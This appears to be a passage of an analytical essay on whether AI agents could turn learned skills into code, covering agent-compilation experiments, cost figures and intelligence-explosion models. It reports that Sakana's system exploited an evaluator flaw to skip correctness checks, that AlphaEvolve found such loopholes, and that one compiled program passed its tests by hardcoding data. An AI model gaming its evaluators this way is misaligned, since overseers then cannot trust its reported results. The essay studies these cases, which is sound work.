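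MirrorCode is good evidence that an AI could do the conversion when a suitable program exists. An agent that can infer 40 commands from their outputs could presumably also infer how its own network sorts invoices, if the network follows rules. But MirrorCode is little evidence about coverage, because every target was a program to begin with. The researchers knew that 16,000 lines were enough for gotree, but nobody knows how many it would take to match a language model's judgement of an argument. The original programs also give exactly the same output every time, which makes any mistake in the copy easy to find.

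### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

In two results from autumn 2026, AI systems found algorithms that experts had missed for decades. These results weaken a sceptic's argument that, because people have not written a short program for recognising sarcasm, none is likely to exist.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a logical formula can be true at once. Each clause has three variables, as in "a or b or not c". There are 2^n ways to assign true or false to n variables. Before 2026, the best methods needed about 1.31^n steps, so each extra variable added about 31 per cent to the time.

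In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis. It says that there is some fixed number c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many researchers relied on it to argue that other problems have no fast algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as, apart from a smaller factor,

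2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant K. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 3 × 10^18 operations to write that many tokens, which would take a B200 about 20 minutes at its rated speed. The real time would be longer, and Anthropic has not said how large the model is. A model that makes good guesses doesn't need the huge amount of computation that Hutter's blind search through proofs requires.

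The new algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with its current parameters, the algorithm tries every possibility unless the logical formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Adjusting the parameters would not help much. Even if K were 1, the formula above would not fall below 1.31^n until n exceeded 10^160. The programs that engineers use to solve logical formulas, some with millions of variables, are still far faster because they exploit patterns in real problems.

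Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, calls complexity theory the best example of mathematicians solving puzzles about a model and forgetting the original problem. When the mathematician Jack Edmonds tried to define an efficient algorithm in 1965, he started from the dictionary definition, "adequate in operation or performance". OpenAI's algorithm doesn't meet that standard on any formula that a computer could store.

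It also doesn't speed up every hard problem. According to Computational Complexity, it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that assumed the exponential time hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Anyone who used those results to argue that a particular skill can't have a faster program now needs another argument.

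### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

A faster way to multiply matrices would matter more for AI, since matrix multiplication makes up most of a forward pass. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n by n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each divided into two by two blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the method recursively to the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). According to OpenAI, its AI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026.

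OpenAI's proof showed that such an algorithm exists but did not construct one. Pass (2026) then gave an explicit version in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. It starts from a trick with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². To multiply one polynomial, A, by each of a series of others, P₁, P₂ and so on, Pass multiplies A by differences such as P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃. When he adds the results with suitable shifts, everything between the first product and the last cancels, leaving a gap where he stores part of another product. In total, c multiplications yield c + 2 results, although the polynomials have to be slightly longer.

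The gain is tiny for large c, so Pass repeats the trick in many variables at once to multiply it. He then turns the result into a scheme like Strassen's for much larger blocks. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as desired to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

which is about 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100, and approaches 9/4 as c grows. But with c = 10 and 20 variables, the scheme already handles 12^20, or about 4 × 10^21, polynomial products at once. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for one that is faster only on inputs far too large for any real computer.

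The new method's hidden constants are so large that it needs more operations than the schoolbook method to multiply two 8,000 by 8,000 matrices, a typical size for a large language model. If the constants were 1, it would need about 850 times fewer. Strassen's method has modest constants but is still seldom worthwhile on AI chips, because their matrix units are built for the schoolbook method and Strassen's needs extra additions and memory traffic. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying four by four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49. It works at practical sizes but saves only 2 per cent of the multiplications.

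In November OpenAI's AI proved that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. Most experts had expected it to be 2, so they thought much faster algorithms remained to be found. Maier reports that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For two arbitrary 8,000 by 8,000 matrices that is about 300 million, compared with 512 billion for the schoolbook method, so no exact method can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 1,700. A program that replaces a learned skill can still save more than this, because it doesn't have to multiply the matrices at all.

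### Where the score comes from

AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs because its evaluator needs no human help. Proof checking served a similar purpose for the two theorems. The proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it gives a model little guidance during the search. However, it never accepts a wrong proof of the statement it is given. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, whom Clark quotes, thinks AI does best at software tasks when it can build a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its solution against them. The tests catch its mistakes, so a single bad decision seldom ruins the work.

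A search for high scores can also find flaws in the way the evaluator awards them. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made common routines for graphics processors 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon discovered that one program, listed as about 150 times faster, was about three times slower. The system had found a fault in the evaluator that let it avoid the check for correct answers. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with AlphaEvolve, reported that it was also extremely good at finding such loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, and this human work is part of the effort needed to produce the code.

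An AI could score each candidate program for a learned skill by comparing its outputs with the network's answers to a sample of inputs. Many of these answers could come from an agent's records of past work, without any new forward passes, so a shortage of test cases is unlikely to prevent conversion. But this score also rewards programs that copy the network's mistakes.

To avoid this for a skill such as tact, which has no independent test, somebody has to judge the replies. If a search tries 1,000 programs and people spend a minute on each of 100 replies per program, grading takes nearly 1,700 hours. An AI judge would be much faster, but the search would then favour programs whose replies exploit the judge's errors, much as Sakana's system exploited its evaluator.

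## Agents in use that turn repeated work into code

Businesses give AI agents a lot of repetitive work, such as sorting support tickets or updating the same report every week. A basic agent works out each job from scratch. It reads the instructions for its tools, takes a step, looks at the result and decides what to do next, calling a language model for every decision. In some newer systems, a model turns successful runs into a program that then does the job with few or no model calls. This is the closest existing method to the rewriting that *AI 2027* describes, although each program covers only one kind of task and nobody examines the network's weights to write it.

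The idea goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent for the building game Minecraft. Voyager used GPT-4 to choose tasks, such as making a stone shovel, and to write a program for each. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error message and the state of the game and tried again, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the program in a skill library under a description of what it did. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and GPT-4 could call them from the new program.

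Wang and colleagues then tried four unfamiliar tasks in a new world. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without it, Voyager succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36. On the three tasks that both versions always finished, the library reduced the rounds by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The gain was small because GPT-4 still wrote a new program for every task. The systems of 2026 can save more because they rerun stored programs on new data.

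### From recorded runs to tested code

In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Its tasks included moving the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and switching off the other alarms, following every artist in a given genre who had enough followers, and removing songs released before or after a given year. The researchers kept 46 recordings of successful runs, with the model's reasoning, its commands and the apps' replies.

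The system then has to separate the fixed steps from the details that change between requests. In the alarm task, the agent always lists the alarms, finds the right one, changes its time and switches off the rest, but the kind of alarm and the size of the change vary. A single recording can't show which details vary. Programs written from one recording solved 4 of 10 new alarm tasks and 2 of 10 new song tasks, while programs written from three or more recordings solved them all. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) finds fixed steps by giving an agent each input at least twice and checking whether the step's output is identical every time.

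Next, a language model writes the program. In the AppWorld experiment, a second agent turned the recordings into a series of steps. Each step runs code, has a model choose from a list, or has a model write free text. Of the 49 steps in the three finished programs, 46 ran code and three had a model choose from a list, such as choosing which of the music app's genres matched the request. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written specification instead of recordings. A model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines, which fits into a template that engineers have already tested.

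The new program has to pass tests before it replaces the agent. Trooskens and colleagues scan it for security faults, check its syntax, run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with known correct answers. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. In the AppWorld experiment, the second agent runs its program in a working copy of the apps and compares the resulting changes with the recorded ones. One early program passed without doing the job because it contained a list of artists from the recordings and made all its changes to that list.

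Programs that control a screen also need a check on the final result. Bojie Li's *PreAct* (2026) describes a program that filled in the form for a new phone contact and pressed Save without an error, but left no contact in the phone. On a set of 15 phone tasks, Li's agent solved an average of 1.2 more on its second attempt if it stored only programs that had passed such a check, and 1.4 fewer if it stored them all.

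The last part is a fallback for cases the code may not handle. Before each action, Li's system checks that the screen is in the expected state and, if not, hands the task back to the agent. *AUTO* compares the wording of each new input with that of earlier ones and sends unfamiliar inputs to the model. It records the model's answers and periodically uses them to write a new program.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a more gradual method, which Microsoft uses to handle faults in its cloud network. A procedure becomes a hybrid of code and model calls after at least 10 successful runs, if at least 90 per cent of them took the same steps. It becomes pure code after 50 successful hybrid runs, if the model's decisions were at least 99 per cent consistent and a person has reviewed the code. If the code later fails, the system automatically returns the procedure to the hybrid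 form. García-Carrasco and colleagues have not built a fallback, so their results apply only to requests that somebody has already matched to the right program.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

In *FlashScript*, Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026) converted data analysis requests into code. One example is a request to draw a chart if the number of engaged users has fallen by more than 10 per cent. The table compares code with the model it replaced on these requests, the AppWorld tasks, and the function calls tested by Trooskens and colleagues, in which a model turns a sentence into a command with the right values. Where a cell has two figures, the code's comes first. Token counts in the last two columns include only input.

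| | Function calls | Data analysis | AppWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Tasks | 400 | 120, three runs each | 30 |
| Success | 96% (code only) | 100% and 89% | 100% and 97% |
| Tokens per run | 0 and 552 | 321 and 21,986 | 452 and 90,021 |
| Time per run | 0.0045 s and 2.0 s | 1.5 s and 4.3 s | 0.6 s and 46 s |
| Cost per run | $0.0006 and $0.022 | – | $0.00002 and $0.0023 |

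Code did at least as well as the model in both experiments that compared them. Haiku 4.5 sometimes added up daily visits wrongly, even with written guidance from an earlier run. Trooskens and colleagues generated separate code for each of the 400 requests, and all 16 failures appeared in testing, before the code went into use. The 96 per cent for function calls therefore measures how often a model can write correct code for one request, not how well one program handles many different ones.

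The time savings were sometimes proportionally smaller than the token savings. The data analysis programs used 68 times fewer input tokens but ran only 2.9 times faster. Models process input much faster than they generate output, and output fell only from 439 tokens to 95.

Part of the AppWorld saving came from a smaller model. The program sent its few choices to a small model built for such decisions, and its median run cost 98 times less than the agent's, and its average run 139 times less. When García-Carrasco and colleagues sent the choices to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead, the program still solved all 30 tasks, but its average run cost only 20 times less than the agent's. The code therefore accounts for a factor of 20, and the smaller model for the remaining factor of 7.

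Pure code did much worse when the task involved reading. Trooskens and colleagues also tested their method on 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of suppliers. Claude Opus 4.5 found 80.0 per cent of the key fields, such as the invoice number and total, while a program that searched for fixed text patterns found 20.3 per cent. The program took less than a millisecond per invoice, but it got only about one customer name in ten right. A hybrid, in which code managed the work and the model extracted the fields, also found 80.0 per cent. Its median time was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, but repeated attempts on about a tenth of the invoices raised its average to 10.3 seconds.

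Jaber and Jaber tested their system on a series of 300 support tickets, adding new kinds of ticket at three points. Code handled 253 of the tickets and the model handled 47. Using the model for every ticket would have cost an estimated 6.4 times as much. This ratio is almost exactly 300 divided by 47, so running the code added very little to the cost, and the saving could have been much larger only if fewer tickets had gone to the model.

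### The share of an agent's work that can become code

These systems provide some of the most direct evidence on coverage, f, but each of them counts something different.

| Work | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Jaber and Jaber) | 87% | Steps whose output was the same every time |
| AppWorld tasks (García-Carrasco and colleagues) | 94% | Steps that became code |
| Network faults (Malik) | 45% | Runs that used only code |

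None of them is a share of computation, which is what determines the overall gain, but the published costs allow rough estimates.

Jaber and Jaber recorded 560 steps in four kinds of office task. The output never varied when the agent sorted tickets, extracted data or applied a policy. The output was the same in 92.5 per cent of the steps where the agent assigned a priority to a message, but in only 17.5 per cent of those where it wrote a summary.

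But a step can be repeatable and still be impossible to convert into code, as may be true of recognising sarcasm. Of the 560 steps, 480 were model calls, and for half of those the system produced code or a decision tree that passed its tests. It failed on data extraction, even though the outputs never varied, because its program generator could not produce the required format. A good coding model could easily have done so.

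If sorting a message and assigning its priority cost about the same, the calls that the system converted made up about 35 per cent of the agent's total cost. By the formula for the overall gain, converting them could make the agent at most about 1.5 times cheaper. Converting every step with repeatable output would raise that share to about 87 per cent and the limit to nearly 8 times. The true limit for these tasks is probably somewhere between the two, since the system missed some easy conversions and some repeatable steps may need a model.

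Malik's figures are more informative because they come from a system in daily use, which handles tens of thousands of faults a month. At first the agent handled every fault. After eight months, code alone handled about 45 per cent, hybrids about 30 per cent and the agent the remaining 25 per cent. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a hybrid run 1,000 to 5,000. Taking the middle of each range, the average fault went from 30,000 tokens to

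0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400

which is 72 per cent less, or a factor of 3.6. Malik reports that the cost per fault fell by more than 70 per cent. The number of faults roughly doubled over the same period, so the total cost fell by about 40 per cent or more.

This suggests a coverage of about 0.72 for this kind of work, close to the 0.74 implied by the NetHack experiment by Cupiał and colleagues. The estimate assumes that unfamiliar faults need no more tokens than familiar ones. If they need more, conversion removed less of the computation, and something else, such as cheaper models, must have contributed to the fall in cost. The agent handles a quarter of the runs, and these now use 89 per cent of the tokens, so turning every hybrid into pure code would raise the gain only from 3.6 to 4.

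Malik also reports that the system resolves over 90 per cent of common kinds of fault without human help, and that fewer than 5 per cent of its repairs were mistaken. These figures cover the code and the agent together, and Malik did not run a controlled comparison.

### When the code pays for itself

For function calls, Trooskens and colleagues report a one-time cost of 9,600 tokens, after which each run saves the 552 tokens that the model would have used. The two methods have used equal numbers of tokens after

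9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4 runs

so the code is ahead from the 18th run. After 1,000 runs, it has used 57 times fewer tokens.

Now suppose that one run in ten falls back to the model. The average run then uses 55.2 tokens and saves 496.8, which moves the break-even point to

9,600 / 496.8 ≈ 19.3 runs

The code therefore has the lower total token use from the 20th run instead of the 18th, but the fallback matters far more in the long run. After 1,000 runs, the code has used 64,800 tokens. The model would have used 8.5 times as many, compared with 57 times as many if the code never fell back. After 100,000 runs, that ratio would be 5,750 if the code never fell back, but with a fallback rate of 10 per cent it can never exceed 10.

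The AppWorld programs took longer to break even, although each run saved far more tokens. Each program took three to five minutes to write. Counting both the recorded runs and the writing, the song program broke even after 31 runs, the alarm program after 41 and the artist program after 50. A firm that already uses an agent would get the recordings without extra runs, so it would break even sooner. But the benchmark could generate only 24 to 27 distinct versions of each task, so a program run once on each version would never have broken even.

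For screen-based tasks, testing a program before storing it is slow because the system has to perform the whole task again. Li found that compiling and checking a program added 162 per cent to the time of the first run on a phone and 217 per cent on a desktop computer. Even if later runs took no time, the agent would need two of them on the phone and three on the desktop to recover the added time. On the web, later runs were 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent, so the time saved adds up quickly for a task repeated every day.

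### When inputs and interfaces change

Code written for one version of an interface may stop working with the next. In Malik's system, a program failed after a firmware update changed the format of the command output it read. The system returned the procedure to its hybrid form, in which a model could read the new format, and later restored a code-only version.

Such failures may be fairly rare. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) reports that about 5 per cent of its programs for extracting information from websites needed repair during the test period, and that an AI agent repaired them all. But the saving is smaller if a website changes often. If an interface change forced Trooskens and colleagues to write new code every 100 runs, this would add 96 tokens to the average run. Combined with a fallback rate of 10 per cent, that would limit the saving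 to a factor of 3.7.

A system can also leave the most changeable steps to the model. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) store each step of a web task as a plain-language description and add code only when there is enough evidence that the code works. If a check on the code fails, the model follows the description for that step and the rest of the program continues. They tested this on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. They built a library on one version and used it on two later ones. On one version the old library did 1.7 percentage points worse than a library built for that version, and on the other it did 0.6 points better. Other methods that reuse past experience lost 10.6 to 14.4 points.

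Some tasks change too much for a stored program to be useful. Li's system wrote programs to answer questions such as which product sold best in a given year, but almost every one looked for a particular value on a web page, and that value had since changed. The system rejected about 83 per cent of its programs for web tasks and had to use the agent instead.

An instruction can also be too ambiguous to convert. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) used a model to analyse recordings of an agent that changed a playlist to match a to-do list. The system did not produce a program because the recordings did not show whether the agent had added or removed the songs. For a second task, requesting money from a friend, it reduced 34 calls to 11. The program passed 15 of 21 tests on runs that had not been used to build it. All six failures came from one run, in which the person's details were in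 the phone's contacts, whereas the two recordings used to build the program relied only on the payment app's list of friends. The program stopped without sending a request.

Wrong answers are harder to notice when a program doesn't stop. In one test with a loose fallback rule, Jaber and Jaber's system used code for 272 of the 300 tickets, and 133 of those answers (48.9 per cent) did not match the intended categories. It labelled 32 security reports as software bugs. The fallback rule compared only wording, so it treated a new kind of ticket as familiar if the ticket contained familiar words.

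Even the version that achieved the 6.4-fold saving gave answers that did not fit the intended category definitions more than half the time, mainly because the code copied the original agent, which used only three of the six categories. Of the code's 253 answers, 128 were for texts that the model had also labelled, and 96.9 per cent of those matched the model's labels. Nobody measured agreement on the rest, which the model had never labelled.

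### Repetitive tasks and wasteful agents

Most of these researchers deliberately chose repetitive tasks. The 300 support tickets contained only 56 different texts, so reusing past answers from a simple table would have cut the number of model calls to 56. This 5.4-fold reduction is nearly as large as the compiled code's. In the AppWorld experiment, every test request had the same wording as one in the recordings, and only the data in the apps was new. Sabouri and colleagues used 12 request templates with ten versions each, and found that programs written from one run, without the template, often failed on requests with different details. These experiments measure the gain on repetitive work, but they don't show how much of an ordinary user's work is repetitive.

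Commercial interests may also affect the results. Trooskens works at XY.AI Labs, which sells workflow automation, and Jaber and Jaber work at RightNow AI. Malik works for Microsoft and evaluated a Microsoft system. But García-Carrasco and colleagues, who work at a university and declare no competing interests, also found a large saving, so commercial interests can't fully explain the savings.

A more serious problem is that the size of the saving depends on how wasteful the original agent was. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, estimates the cost of collecting five pieces of information from each of 500 web pages. An agent that rereads the whole page at every step would cost $150, an agent that reuses 90 per cent of its earlier processing would cost $15, and a compiled program would cost less than $0.10. The program is therefore more than 1,500 times cheaper than the first agent but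 only more than 150 times cheaper than the second. The AppWorld result varies about as much. Model providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. Code made the average run 139 times cheaper with that discount, and would have made it over 1,500 times cheaper without it. The lower figure is closer to the real saving in computation, because the provider doesn't process the stored text again.

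Agents also make many unnecessary calls. El Yadouni and Li examined recordings of 56 kinds of AppWorld task and counted the calls that looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. In the median task, these made up 51.4 per cent of all calls, although some of the repeats may have been useful checks. An agent that remembered what it had read could avoid most of them without turning any skill into code.

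The system in Ren and Wang's *AgentPRO* (2026) makes an agent more efficient by combining several model requests into one and not reading the same data twice, but the model still writes new code on every run. On 115 AppWorld tasks that the original agent had solved, the improved agent completed 110, using 42 per cent fewer tokens and 7 per cent less time. If the agent that García-Carrasco and colleagues used could have cut its costs by the same 42 per cent, their 20-fold saving from code would have been about 12-fold.

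## What the evidence implies for sudden capability gains after deployment

An agent can become several times cheaper to run after its release without any change to its weights, as Microsoft's system for network faults did over eight months. This saving is on work the agent could already do, so it increases capability only if the owner can use the freed computation to get better results. The gain would surprise people only if it were large and quick.

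### From cheaper skills to better results

If conversion let an agent run on a tenth of the computing power, its owner could run more copies on the same chips, let each copy reason for longer, or put the extra copies to work on AI research. The freed chips probably wouldn't stand idle for long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026, new security rules restricted where the company could run its Astra models. Over the following week, the computing power used to train those models by reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers increased the computing power for other models by enough to offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

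More copies do more work only if nothing else limits them. A server has to keep the whole network in memory as a fallback, and each copy also needs memory for the record of its own text. If memory was already the limit, a tenfold saving in arithmetic won't make room for ten times as many copies. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same problems, and they need supervision. Among successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half.

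Longer reasoning brings diminishing returns. In the chess experiment with Stockfish 3, each doubling of computation added about 63 Elo points. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 210 points, and gaining another 210 would take a further tenfold increase. Extra time also helps only with skills that are still in the network, because running a program longer doesn't improve an answer it has already computed, such as the sum of two numbers.

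Faster AI research could matter most, because better methods improve everything that comes later. But research also needs experiments, and converting an agent's skills to code doesn't make a training run cheaper. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers must work about five times faster to double AI progress, and says another group's forecasting model implies about eight times. Anthropic's estimate implied about 40, which Redwood Research considers much too high. If each further increase by the same factor doubled progress again, researchers working ten times faster would make progress 2.7 times faster by Redwood Research's estimate, 2.2 times by the forecasting model's, and 1.5 times by Anthropic's. Extra copies would probably help less than extra speed, because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

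### Three scenarios in months of progress

The formula for the overall gain, 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), gives a rough idea of how big a jump conversion could cause. That jump can be compared with the ordinary rate of improvement in AI software efficiency, which the research organisation Forethought reviews in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. Overall, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every 6 months.

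In the table, f and s are assumptions, not measurements.

| Skills converted | Assumed f | Assumed s | Overall gain | Months of progress (6-month doubling) | Range (3.6 to 8 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work only | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Many reasoning steps as well | 0.7 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 | 6 to 14 |
| Most cognition | 0.95 | 100 | 17 | 24 | 15 to 33 |

For example, converting many reasoning steps leaves 0.3 + 0.7/100 = 0.307 of the original computation, a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. That is 1.7 doublings, or about 10 months at 6 months per doubling.

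The 0.3 figure for routine work is a guess about a general assistant that does a mixture of jobs. A coverage of 0.7 is close to what the network-fault system and the NetHack experiment achieved, but both did repetitive work. Applying it to a general model assumes that code could also replace much of what the model now writes out token by token, such as tracking a search or checking a list of cases. A coverage of 0.95 would require code for judging arguments and choosing words, and no experiment has come close to that. A saving factor of 100 may also be too high for such skills, because accelerators already multiply matrices very quickly.

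The computation needed to choose between code and network, and to check the result, matters most when coverage is high. If this overhead is 5 per cent of the original computation, the gain from converting most cognition falls from 17-fold to 9-fold, or from 24 months to 19. The gain from converting only routine work hardly changes.

These months measure only running costs. Converting most of a model's cognition to code would give its owner today's answers at the price expected in two years, which is a much smaller gain than having the model expected in two years. Conversion also takes time. Microsoft's system took eight months to become 3.6 times cheaper, which by the same calculation equals 11 months of progress. That is faster than the usual rate but not sudden, and it applied to a single job. A sudden jump would require an AI to convert a large part of its own work within weeks.

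### Distillation and falling prices

Developers already make AI much cheaper without rewriting its skills as code. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. At the median rate, prices fall by a factor of 17 in about nine months. Better networks probably account for most of this fall, though competition and better chips account for some of it.

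Distillation is one of the methods. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller networks on them, without having to find out how R1 solved the problems. R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics test. A network with about 15 billion parameters scored 69.7 per cent with 2.5 times less computation per token, and one with under 8 billion scored 55.5 per cent with about five times less.

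Distillation modestly reduces the computation needed for every skill, while conversion to code greatly reduces it for some skills. Code that needs almost no computation would have to replace 60 per cent of the original computation to match a 2.5-fold reduction across all skills. A developer can use both methods, but in practice the savings overlap and don't fully multiply, because a better-designed agent also avoids some of the unnecessary calls that code would have removed.

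Falling model prices also weaken the incentive to convert skills into code. A program takes time to write and test, and it saves less money each month if the model it replaces keeps getting cheaper. An AI company would still want to convert a skill it uses billions of times a day, but for less common skills, waiting for the next small model may be easier.

### Tools and scaffolding added after training

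Software around a model can raise its capability without retraining it from scratch. In 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed such improvements, which they called post-training enhancements. These included giving a model tools, prompting it better, letting it choose among several of its own answers, and scaffolding, which is code that organises many model calls to complete a larger task. To compare the enhancements, they estimated how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some, more than twenty times. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

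Forethought cites gains of this kind that occasionally reached about a hundredfold in a particular domain. If training efficiency doubles every six months, a fivefold gain equals 14 months of progress and a 20-fold gain equals 26 months. These figures come from models that had little practice using tools. Developers now train models to use tools and to reason at length, so the same additions would help less today.

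Newer experiments still show large effects. In NetHack, the searchable log of earlier games nearly doubled one agent's progress with the same model, and the library of hand-written skills nearly tripled other models' progress while saving tokens. A model that wrote a similar library for itself would suddenly become more capable and cheaper to run.

Scaffolding is a more likely source of surprising capability gains after release than converting skills to code is on its own. Scaffolding can let a model finish tasks it used to fail, whereas most conversions reduce the computation needed for tasks it could already do. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because code that an agent writes to save tokens may also prevent mistakes.

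### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

A gain of ten or twenty months would matter far more if it led to further gains. Forethought asks what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed the same once AI could do all AI research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

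A simplified example shows how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the three papers they need in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within eight months, although a physical limit would eventually stop them.

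Forethought expresses the strength of the loop as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so if one takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

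Epoch AI has estimated r from past progress in several fields. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common planning and scheduling method), 1.4 for image recognition (plausibly 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Forethought raises its estimate for AI software as a whole to between 1 and 4, because several kinds of improvement multiply each other and because new abilities matter as well as efficiency. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made those past gains while their computing power was growing fast. Progress would speed up if r were above 1, but the range includes values on both sides of 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether it would.

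How long an acceleration could last depends on how much better software can get. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. It also expects that training the first AI able to automate research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. In a later paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after that point, a range they based partly on interviews and regard as especially speculative. They thought there was a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress. Converting most cognition to code, with its 17-fold gain, would supply little more than one of those orders of magnitude.

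### Why conversion is a one-off gain

In Forethought's model, conversion speeds up research without changing r. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes 30 days, five doublings take 300 days. If conversion makes research 2.7 times faster, the same five take about 110 days. Each doubling still takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, though, and the fifth takes 36 days. Conversion can fit the same progress into less time, but it can't make progress accelerate if r is below 1.

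If converting each new network to code makes it ten times more efficient, the improvement from one generation to the next is the same as it would have been without code.

The gain compounds only if later rounds produce savings that earlier ones missed. Suppose an AI converts its easiest skills first, so that it converts 72 per cent of its computation in the first round, 36 per cent of the remainder in the second, 18 per cent in the third, and so on, halving each round. Its total efficiency gain rises from 3.6 times to 5.6, 6.8 and 7.5 times, and never exceeds 8.2 times. If the AI instead learned enough in each round to convert 72 per cent of the remainder again, four rounds would reduce its computation by a factor of over 160. Nobody has measured a second round. AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which shows that AI-written code can speed up the training of the AI's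 successor, but that gain is far too small to sustain an intelligence explosion.

Converting learned skills to code could matter more if training time is the main obstacle. Training a new model can take months, which limits how quickly one generation can build the next. Forethought lists several ways around this, including modifying parts of an existing system and moving from trained networks to explicitly designed AI that needs fewer experiments. An AI that rewrote its own learned skills as code would be doing both.

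### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For an AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky's evidence for a high k comes partly from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not require exponentially more natural selection. Humans then invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use any of these to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how their neurons work. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in all these ways, for example by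 rewriting its own software, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

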